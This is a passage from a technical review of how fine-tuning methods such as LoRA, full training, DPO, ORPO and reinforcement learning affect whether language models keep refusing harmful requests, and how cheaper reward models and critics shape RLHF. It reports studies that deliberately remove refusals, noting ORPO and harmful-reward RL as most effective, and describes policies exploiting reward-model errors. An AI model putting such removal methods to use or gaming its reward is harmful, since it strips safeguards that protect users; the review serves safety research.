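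Before each update, ASAM shifts the weights by a small amount $\epsilon$, chosen to raise the loss $L$ as much as possible within a radius $\rho$. It scales the shift to the size of each weight. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each kind of training.

| Model | 100 examples: all weights | 100: ASAM | 100: LoRA | 5,000 examples: all weights | 5,000: ASAM | 5,000: LoRA |
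|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
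| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, LoRA weakened safety far less than full fine-tuning did, but its advantage shrank with more data. For the Llama version with 256 safety examples, the gap in the share of harmful requests answered was 61 percentage points after 100 harmless examples and 16 points after 5,000. After 5,000 examples, the LoRA-trained model answered 58.8% of harmful requests and the fully fine-tuned model answered 74.8%. The LoRA-trained model may well be more dangerous, however, because it was still competent, scoring 64.5 on MMLU against 30.6 for the other.

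ASAM helped the Qwen models a good deal at 100 examples and the Llama models only modestly. With 5,000 examples, it no longer helped the released Qwen model.

The later training method also changed which model looked most durable. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples was safer than the released one, but after LoRA training on the same 100 examples, the released version was the safest of the three. Qwen showed a similar reversal at 5,000 examples. LoRA left both versions with added safety training less safe than the released model, although they had started out safer (0% versus 7.3%). A researcher who tested only one method could therefore conclude either that extra safety training makes refusals last longer or that it makes them wear off sooner.

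Restoring refusals after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples also reduced reading performance less in the LoRA-trained models. Their scores on the BoolQ reading test fell by less than a point, while those of two of the fully fine-tuned models fell by more than ten.

LoRA can damage safety more than training all the weights does, as it did in Gong and colleagues' attack on Llama 2 with ten harmful examples. It can also change a model's internal signals considerably. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-chat to recognize harmful requests paired with safe replies. After LoRA fine-tuning, the same probes lost more than 10% of their accuracy in every layer. Cao and colleagues' probes still worked almost perfectly on their fine-tuned models, but those probes read the signals at the end of the request and didn't include a reply.

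### Learning rates that can't be compared directly

The full-training and LoRA runs in *When Safety Routing Breaks* differed in more than which weights could move. All made five passes through the data, but with these settings:

| Later training | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates for 100 examples | Updates for 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.00005 | 20 | 25 | 1,250 |
| ASAM | 0.00005 | 10 | 50 | 2,500 |
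| LoRA | 0.0002 | 32 | 20 | 785 |

LoRA's learning rate was four times as high, but this doesn't necessarily mean the comparison was biased against it. The learning rate applies to the small matrices $A$ and $B$, which affect the model only through the resulting change in $W$.

The first update shows the difference. Since $B$ starts at zero, only $B$ has an effect on the loss that training can improve at that point, and the Adam optimizer moves each of its entries by about the learning rate $\eta$. The change to one entry of $W$ is then roughly

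$$|\Delta W_{ij}|\approx\eta\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{r}\pm A_{kj}\Big|$$

These runs set $\alpha=64$ and $r=32$, so $\alpha/r$ is 2. A common way to initialize $A$ for a layer with 4,096 inputs is to draw its entries uniformly between −1/64 and 1/64, and a sum of 32 such numbers with random signs is typically about 0.05. LoRA's first step therefore changes a weight by about 0.0002 × 2 × 0.05, or 0.00002, while full training changes the same weight by about 0.00005. LoRA's first step was thus less than half as large despite its higher learning rate, and LoRA also took fewer steps. Later steps are harder to compare because $A$ and $B$ both change.

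Learning rates for LoRA and full training have no standard conversion. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* used both methods to train refusals, with a rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* tested durability with harmless fine-tuning at 50 times that full-training rate. This was 2.5 times the rate of the SFT that had taught its model the extra refusals, and 50 times the rate of the DPO. A developer who trains refusals with small updates can't expect them to withstand much larger updates later.

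A fairer comparison would tune each method separately until the models had learned the new task equally well, then compare their refusals. This is difficult with Alpaca, which has no standard test of success.

### How much of the damage comes from harsh training?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the safety loss that researchers attribute to harmless data. They fine-tuned released chat models on Dolly and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one update. Where a lower learning rate slowed training, they used more passes.

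For Llama-2-7B-Chat, better fine-tuning settings cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 15.96% to 4.62% on AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The model's conversation score rose slightly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so it didn't keep refusing simply because it had failed to learn from the fine-tuning. The table also includes two smaller models and a set of jailbreaks. The last column shows how well the models handle complex but harmless prompts.

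| Model and later training | AdvBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, default settings | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 3.72% | 44.40% | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default settings | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned settings | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3B, default settings | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.9 |
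| Phi-3-3B, tuned settings | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.6 |

On AdvBench, LoRA's ASR was 12 points lower than that of full training with default settings, but only 0.9 points lower than that of well-tuned full training. For this model at least, tuning full training well gave most of LoRA's apparent protection. Much of the 61-point gap in *When Safety Routing Breaks* may likewise come from its harsh settings for full training, which used a learning rate of 0.00005. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 2 diverged early at that rate, and extra passes didn't bring its ASR back down. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm rose with the learning rate up to about the same value, then leveled off.

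Better settings helped much less with jailbreaks than with plain harmful requests. They eliminated 63% to 79% of the harmful answers on AdvBench, depending on the model, but only 15% to 20% of those on WildJailbreak. Some of those jailbreaks probably also worked before the fine-tuning. The tuned models did worse on harmless prompts too, so part of their safety may be a greater tendency to refuse. Qwen still answered 13% of plain harmful requests and Phi 18%, rates a company would hardly accept.

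The choice of dataset also mattered. With ORCA, another instruction dataset, Llama 2's attack success rate stayed below 0.2% without any special tuning. Kim and colleagues checked whether ORCA was safer because it resembled safety data, but they measured very little similarity for any dataset, so similarity explains little of the difference.

Large updates may push the model out of a small region of weights in which it still refuses. In one set of experiments, the attack success rate tended to be higher when fine-tuning had moved the weights further. Adding random noise to the weights also eliminated refusals, while ordinary performance declined only slowly. Refusals may therefore be more sensitive than other abilities to large changes of any kind.

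### Choosing settings by task accuracy

Kim and colleagues needed a lot of trial and error to find the best settings, and a customer who never measures safety might not find them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues tested what happens when people choose settings the usual way, by accuracy on the new task. They trained four chat models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, using two ranks, two choices of which layers to adapt, and up to five passes over the data. The table shows how often a judge model, Llama Guard 3, marked the answers to 1,840 harmful prompts as harmful. Each result comes from the most accurate version.

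| Model | Before | School math | Science with reasoning | ARC (multiple choice) | BoolQ (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter models mostly ended within three points of where they started. Harm generally rose during the first pass or two and then fell, so a study that stops early could measure a model when it is most harmful. The main exception, Qwen on ARC, is partly a measurement error. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and these models began to answer harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe.

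Even for coherent models, the conclusion could depend on the test. After training on school math, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails.

These results are reassuring for a company with a narrow, checkable task, but they don't show that careful LoRA training is safe in general. Selecting by accuracy requires tasks with known correct answers, which excludes open-ended instruction data such as Alpaca. Training on Alpaca nearly always weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs.

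### Changing the training objective

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept LoRA and its settings fixed (rank 16, a batch size of 2 and a learning rate of 0.00002) while comparing SFT, DPO and ORPO with SFT plus a KL penalty and two variants that change the prompts. Conditional fine-tuning adds a control word that marks the desired behavior. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, in the hope that the model will then show that behavior only on request. They measured training in tokens to make datasets with long and short answers comparable.

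The models were fine-tuned on school math, engineering, law or cybersecurity, then tested with five standard jailbreaks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attack success rate (ASR) hardly differed between objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the differences had grown, most clearly in mathematics, where models trained with SFT and DPO lost the most robustness and those trained with ORPO lost the least. A customer can therefore choose an objective for a short training run by how well it teaches the task, but has to consider safety as well for a longer run.

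ORPO's safety advantage came with lower math accuracy. After training on 800,000 tokens of school math, the ORPO version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the problems. With inoculation prompting, the attack success rate was 9.3% and the model solved 73.5%. ORPO may have preserved refusals partly because it taught the model less.

Averaged over all training lengths and jailbreaks, the differences were small. In law, the six objectives ranged from 11.8% to 12.3%, with margins of error of nearly two points. Even in mathematics, the intervals for SFT (8.5%) and ORPO (6.8%) overlapped. The KL penalty, which the paper describes as protective, had the highest average in that domain, at 11.5%.

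The training data also differed between methods, even though the tasks were matched. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, so both included some safety training that SFT lacked. This could help explain ORPO's low ASR, though DPO had the same advantage and still lost robustness. Their formula for DPO also omits the reference model, which normally limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. If their code matches the formula, the DPO result may not apply to standard DPO.

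Yoon, Jeung and colleagues showed in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (ICML 2026) that fine-tuning on harmless preference pairs can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Removing refusals and restoring them

The ranking changes when the later training is deliberately harmful. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* compared six methods for removing refusals from four released chat models and then restoring those refusals. Four were SFT methods that train few parameters: LoRA, LoRA on a quantized model (QLoRA), a version that adjusts the rank during training (AdaLoRA), and IA3, which only rescales some internal signals. The other two were DPO and ORPO, which also trained small added matrices, so "LoRA" in this study means SFT through LoRA.

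ORPO removed refusals most effectively, and IA3 had little effect. SFT through LoRA needed the fewest examples but damaged general ability more than ORPO did. It lowered the average score on four benchmarks from 74.7 to 68.5, while ORPO lowered it to 73.6. Gemma 2 resisted all the methods except ORPO. Its developer's safety training may explain this, but the four models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

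DPO restored refusals best overall. On Llama models whose refusals ORPO had removed, DPO lowered the unsafety score (the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer) by 0.76, twice as much as ORPO did. But it had no effect on Llama models whose refusals LoRA or QLoRA had removed, while the other methods lowered those models' scores by 0.18 to 0.32. DPO also lowered the Llama models' general ability by 4 to 12 points. A team that repairs an untrusted model with DPO needs to test the result, because DPO's success depends on how someone else removed the refusals.

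The researchers think ORPO is so good at removing safety because its imitation term trains the model directly to write the preferred answer, which in this case is harmful. DPO lacks that term and can simply make refusals less likely. When safety is being restored, they argue, imitation leads a model to copy the surface of the safe examples, while DPO teaches a more general preference for safer answers. They support their explanation of removal by decoding the layers of Gemma 2 on a single prompt, but their explanation of restoration remains a conjecture.

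Another problem was that the preferred answers in the restoration data only had to be less harmful than the rejected ones, and many weren't refusals. Training on this data with ORPO was meant to improve safety, but it raised the unsafety score by 0.19 to 0.40 on Gemma 2 models that had resisted safety removal. ORPO, which includes an imitation term, did the most harm of the methods tested.

ORPO therefore preserved safety best in the experiments of Vennemeyer and colleagues and removed it most effectively here. The answer pairs can explain both results. Their pairs marked unsafe answers as rejected, while the pairs here marked harmful answers as preferred and refusals as rejected. ORPO seems to train a model toward whichever answers are marked as preferred, so its effect on refusals depends mostly on the data.

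### Reinforcement learning as the later method

A customer can also fine-tune with online reinforcement learning, which tends to preserve a model's existing abilities. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied how it affects safety when the reward is a simple check of a math answer or a piece of code. They report that, unlike SFT, this training maintained or improved safety on five sets of harmful prompts.

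Their theory groups a model's possible answers to a prompt into types. For type $R$, $s(R)$ is the chance that the answer is safe and $g(R)$ the chance that it earns the reward. As at the RLHF optimum, training multiplies the probability of each type by a weight $w(R)=e^{g(R)/\beta}$, up to a constant. The average safety then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(s(R),w(R)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[w(R)\big]}$$

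The covariance in the numerator measures whether safe answers tend to earn more reward or less. If reward and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

This theory leaves out the usual cause of the loss of safety, which is that in a real network all prompts share the same weights. Training on mathematics can therefore change the response to a request for a weapon. The theory assumes that training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. If that were true, SFT on harmless data wouldn't weaken refusals either, because the data contains no harmful prompts.

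The experiments are more relevant, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on school math, which rarely weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs, even with SFT. They compared these models with SFT models that other groups had trained on different data.

Reinforcement learning with a harmful reward can do more damage than harmful SFT, partly because the model keeps its other abilities. *Bait* (2026), which proposes a defense against such training, cites several studies that found this. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training it with a harmful reward, the model kept its other abilities.

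## Cheaper parts inside the reinforcement-learning loop

Some teams keep online reinforcement learning but make its parts cheaper. They train the policy through LoRA, store the reward model in 4 bits or use a smaller one, and shrink the critic or drop it. A poor reward model sets the wrong training target. If it scores certain harmful replies above a refusal, successful training will teach the policy to give those replies, and that behavior could last as well as good refusals would have. LoRA and a poor critic mostly affect how the policy learns rather than the target itself, so the risk is that the policy learns the right behavior only weakly.

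Little of the research on these savings measured safety. A Google study checked whether its policies gave harmless answers. The other studies measured rewards, general preferences, mathematics or agent tasks. None of the studies reported whether models still refuse harmful requests after further fine-tuning.

### Low-rank policies and reward models

By 2023, researchers were running PPO with LoRA to save memory. Santacroce and colleagues saved more with Hydra-RLHF, which gives one language model two output layers, one for predicting the next word and one for scoring answers, and separate LoRA matrices for the policy and the critic. With the matrices switched off, the same model serves as the reference and the reward model. PPO then needs one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model instead of four, which cut the models' memory use from 53.2 GB with ordinary LoRA to 15.9 GB.

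Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory to process four examples at a time instead of one, which cut the time per example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. With GPT-4 as the judge, Hydra's average win rate over four datasets was 55.5%, against 50.7% for ordinary LoRA and 48.6% for SFT. Sharing one set of LoRA matrices between the policy and the critic lowered the win rate to 46.5%. They never ran PPO on all the weights because of the resources it would require, so their 220 GB figure for its memory use is an estimate, and their results don't show how much quality is lost by using LoRA instead.

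*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) compares a LLaMA 7B model trained with PPO through rank-8 LoRA with one that other researchers had trained by updating all its weights. The LoRA run used two 80 GB GPUs instead of eight. Judges preferred the LoRA model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the fully trained model. The LoRA model had trained for 100 steps and the other for the equivalent of 40, so the result is better read as a tie than as a win for LoRA.

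Sun and colleagues also removed the KL penalty, and the win rate did not drop. They suspect that LoRA keeps the policy close to its starting point. A low rank alone doesn't guarantee this, though, and they lacked the resources for the full training runs needed to check their explanation.

In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google made the comparison that the academic group lacked the resources for. They trained reward models and policies both with LoRA and by updating all the weights, on tasks ranging from summarization to operating a phone. They trained the policies with a version of REINFORCE that, like PPO, samples fresh answers and uses a critic. The prompts for the harmlessness task came from attempts to provoke harmful answers, and a larger model judged whether each reply was harmless. The table shows the share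 of replies judged harmless.

| PaLM 2 policy | SFT | Reinforcement learning, all weights | Reinforcement learning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 66.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Middle | 70.3% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Largest | 75.5% | 96.6% | 96.4–98.2% |

For the largest policy, the range covers four LoRA ranks, and rank 1 scored highest. Reinforcement learning scored much higher than SFT, while LoRA and full training scored almost the same. However, a policy that refused everything would also score near 100%, and Google measured helpfulness on separately trained policies. The main results don't include prefilling or jailbreaks from outside the training distribution. They show that reinforcement learning with LoRA can train a policy to give harmless answers, but not whether that safety is shallow.

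The measured savings were smaller than one might expect from simple arithmetic. On the harmlessness task, LoRA cut peak memory by 57% for the reward model but by only 20% for the reinforcement-learning stage, where training ran 1.3 times as fast. LoRA alone leaves the frozen models in memory. Hydra reduces that memory use by sharing one base model among the four roles.

### A reward model in 4 bits

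Storing a 7-billion-parameter reward model in 4 bits instead of 16 saves about 10 GB. That is a small saving for full PPO, but it is close to a fifth of the memory the models occupied in Santacroce and colleagues' ordinary LoRA setup. Teams that quantize a reward model usually check that its benchmark accuracy has barely changed.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) found that this check misses most of what changes. The study compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of eight reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. A decision "flips" when the 4-bit version prefers a different answer from the 16-bit one. Across four quantization methods, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions flipped. The table shows some of the results for two of these methods: NF4, which places its 16 levels where weights are most common, and plain rounding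 to evenly spaced levels.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, NF4 | Flips, NF4 | Flips, plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.54% | 85.46% | 6.83% | 12.33% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% | 7.04% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.20% | 92.29% | 2.38% | 3.02% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.21% | 1.61% |

NF4 changed the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model by only 0.03 points, but it changed 119 of the model's decisions. Sixty went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so their effects on accuracy almost canceled out.

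Flips happen mostly where the model had little preference to begin with. Let $m$ be the margin, the score of one answer minus the score of the other in 16-bit form. If quantization adds a random error to the margin, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the decision flips when the error is large enough to carry the margin past zero:

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

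$\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. When the margin equals one noise unit ($|m|=\sigma$), the chance of a flip is $\Phi(-1)$, or 16%. At three noise units, it is $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. In the paper, between 89% and 100% of flips occurred at margins below two noise units. Under NF4, a quarter of the smallest model's comparisons had margins this small, compared with only 7% of the largest model's, which is why small reward models have more flips.

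For reward models that output a single score, the approximation overestimated the overall flip rate in all 30 settings tested, typically by 20% to 45%. This remains unexplained. For chat models that judge by naming the better answer, it sometimes underestimated the rate. It predicted 23.6% flips for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but the actual rate was 37.6% because that judge also flipped on pairs with wide margins. The approximation also doesn't predict whether flips will be harmful or beneficial. A team with data similar to its training prompts can get a more accurate estimate by measuring the flip rate on a few hundred examples. This gave an average error of 0.99 points on new pairs, compared with 2.35 for the approximation.

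Calling the error "noise" could also mislead a team about training. The errors look random across many pairs, but a quantized reward model gives a particular answer essentially the same wrong score every time, so sampling that answer again won't average the error away. If the model overrates a type of harmful reply, it will consistently reward that type during PPO.

The effect of these flips depends on how the scores are used. Shewale and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 sampled answers to 2,319 mathematics problems. Across four models with up to 3 billion parameters, NF4 turned 104 correct picks into wrong ones and 80 wrong picks into correct ones, a difference within chance. They then tested a harder choice between one correct solution and three wrong ones that another model had written to be persuasive. In this test, plain rounding caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful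 ones across four small models, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model picked a wrong solution 10.5% of the time, up from 5.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model was unaffected. NF4 also did net harm in this family of models, but it made models in another family less likely to pick a wrong solution.

Shewale and colleagues tested only scoring and selection, without training a policy, and their selection tests were all in mathematics. During PPO training, a policy drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates, so the best-of-16 test may understate the danger. The adversarial test may overstate it, because the policy isn't a deliberate adversary.

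Their figures suggest that, if memory is fixed, quantizing a large reward model is better than using a small one at full precision. An 8-billion-parameter reward model in 4 bits takes about 5 GB, less than a 3-billion-parameter one in 16 bits, and it scored higher on RewardBench (94.87% against 93.20%).

### Small reward models and overoptimization

Any learned reward model, quantized or not, is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy trained hard against it eventually learns to exploit its mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter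 policy against each proxy.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score also rose at first, then leveled off and fell. A team without a gold model sees only the rising proxy score.

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with simple formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. For PPO and for picking the best of $n$ answers, the gains were roughly

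$$R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd)$$

The constants $a$ and $a'$ reflect how much the proxy helps at first, and $b$ and $b'$ reflect how quickly its errors offset that benefit. The gain in the PPO formula peaks where the slope is zero, at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

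For PPO, $a$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, and larger ones had a smaller $b$. For example, if $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 with a gain of 1.36. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 20 and raises the gain to 1.79. A smaller reward model therefore gives a lower peak at a smaller KL divergence.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Policy size hardly mattered. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that OpenAI's pairing of a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy was less risky than it sounds. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn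 that this result may depend on their settings.

Their gold model scored general preference, not safety. A similar pattern may explain why false refusals rose steeply as the policy moved further from its starting point when Janiak and colleagues used PPO on safety data. If the reward model gives refusals high scores without reliably distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing more often raises the score and makes the policy worse.

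Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. When $K$ is small, the policy can't move far enough to exploit what the reward model has learned. Once $K$ passes the order of $\log M$, the data has no more to offer, and further optimization risks chasing errors. A hundred times as much data adds only $\log 100$, or 4.6, to the useful KL budget. For scale, picking the best of 16 answers uses about 1.8, and picking the best of 8,192 uses about 8.

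The data are much stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. But for the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better by a significant margin.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. A team therefore can't apply the formula's KL limit directly to a PPO run. In the theory, only the comparisons relevant to a given prompt count toward its budget. If 1% of a preference dataset concerns harmful requests, the useful KL budget for those requests is about 4.6 nats lower than the full dataset's size suggests. A reward model may therefore support much more optimization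 for helpfulness than for refusals.

### What critic error does to an update

A critic's mistakes matter less than a reward model's, at least when PPO uses the critic only as a baseline. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a harmful request, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. An accurate critic predicts 0.5. The table shows how strongly each sampled answer pushes the model toward refusing, with this critic and a badly wrong one.

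| Critic's prediction | Push when the model refused | Push when it complied | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2.0 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.25 |

The wrong critic makes each update erratic, and one refusal even makes refusing less likely, but the average push is unchanged. This holds in general. If the critic's error in state $s$ is $b(s)$ and doesn't depend on the next token $y$, its average contribution is

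$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid s)=0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. PPO's clipping makes the cancellation approximate. A poor baseline therefore costs samples and stability but doesn't change what training aims for.

Most PPO setups also use the critic in a second way, called bootstrapping. They don't wait for the final reward but judge a token partly by the critic's prediction a few tokens later. With the reward arriving only at the end, the estimate over $k$ tokens is

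$$\hat A^{(k)}=V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction. Errors in $V(s_t)$ still cancel on average, but errors in $V(s_{t+k})$ depend on which token the policy chose, so they don't cancel. If the critic overestimates the value of partial answers with an agreeable opening, PPO will favor such openings even when the reward model would have given the finished answer a lower score. Bootstrapping makes updates less noisy but introduces this bias.

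A setting called $\lambda$ controls the mixture. With $\lambda=0.95$ and an answer of 100 tokens, the estimate based on the actual reward has a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or 0.6%, at the first token. The credit assigned to the opening tokens therefore depends almost entirely on the critic. Qi and colleagues showed that much of a model's safety depends on those tokens, so a weak critic would worry a safety team most there. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes the critic's bias but brings back the noise.

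### Small critics and no critic

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested how small a critic can be when training Qwen3 policies on mathematics. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the scores of an 8-billion-parameter policy, though less than a full-size critic did. A single critic with 1.7 billion parameters worked for the 8-billion-parameter policy but failed for a 14-billion-parameter one, which did learn with a 4-billion-parameter critic.

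Averaging two small critics helped only when their predictions differed. Critics that start from the same pretrained model and see the same data make nearly identical predictions, so Liu and colleagues split the sampled answers to each prompt between them. Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters could then guide the 14-billion-parameter policy, with about 20% less peak memory than ordinary PPO. The complete method beat ordinary PPO by about 3 points on the larger policies. It also skips updates where the two critics agree closely and changes how training encourages exploration, so the gain can't be credited to the small critics alone.

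A test with software agents shows how an average can hide the damage. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do household tasks in a text simulation, using a method that sets subgoals and relies on a critic. The table shows success rates over three runs, including the rate for tasks where the agent must find and place two objects.

| Policy | Critic | All tasks | Two-object tasks |
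|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 87.5% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 97.4% | 95.5% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 96.1% | 88.9% |

The smallest critic lowered performance by 8 points overall but by 52 on the two-object tasks. A safety team that looked only at the average attack success rate could similarly miss that a model had stopped refusing one kind of harmful request. The drop seems to depend on whether the critic is capable enough for the task. The critic's size relative to the policy doesn't explain it, because the 7-billion-parameter policy had a relatively smaller critic and lost little performance.

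Dropping the critic altogether is the more common economy. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the better choice depends on the batch size, meaning the number of sampled answers per update. They describe each method by how well its average update points in the ideal direction, $c$, and by how noisy its updates are, $\nu$. With a batch of $B$ answers, the expected agreement with the ideal direction is about

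$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't raise the agreement above $c$. Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and GRPO has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$. With 25 answers, PPO's agreement is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.24. The two are equal at about 430 answers, and with 1,600, PPO's agreement is 0.78 and GRPO's is 0.89.

PPO's lead also disappeared at larger batch sizes in the language-model runs. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. In computer-terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computing time (91 against 342 GPU-hours). At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computing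 time.

Small teams usually drop the critic to save memory, but they also use small batches, where a critic helps most. However, Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the grading tests. A critic for refusals would have no such answer key unless the team wrote one. The study didn't vary the critic's size, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting.

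GRPO has another weakness when it works with a learned reward model. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, tiny differences in score count as much as large ones. Four good refusals with scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 get advantages of 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, the same as they would with scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the differences are only quantization error, that error affects training as much as real differences in quality would. Wei and colleagues point out that this division can overweight uninformative groups, and they used Dr. GRPO, a variant without it, for their main control experiments. Quantization error gives a team with a 4-bit reward model an extra reason to use Dr. GRPO.

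### Wrong targets and weak refusals

These experiments measured mathematics, agent success or general preference, so a team that uses cheaper parts in its loop must diagnose the cause itself if its model turns out unsafe. The remedy depends on that cause. If the reward model prefers a harmful reply, a better critic, more training steps or a switch from LoRA to full training will only help the policy learn to produce it. If the reward model is right but the refusals are shallow, extra steps do little, because a policy that refuses already receives nearly the full reward.

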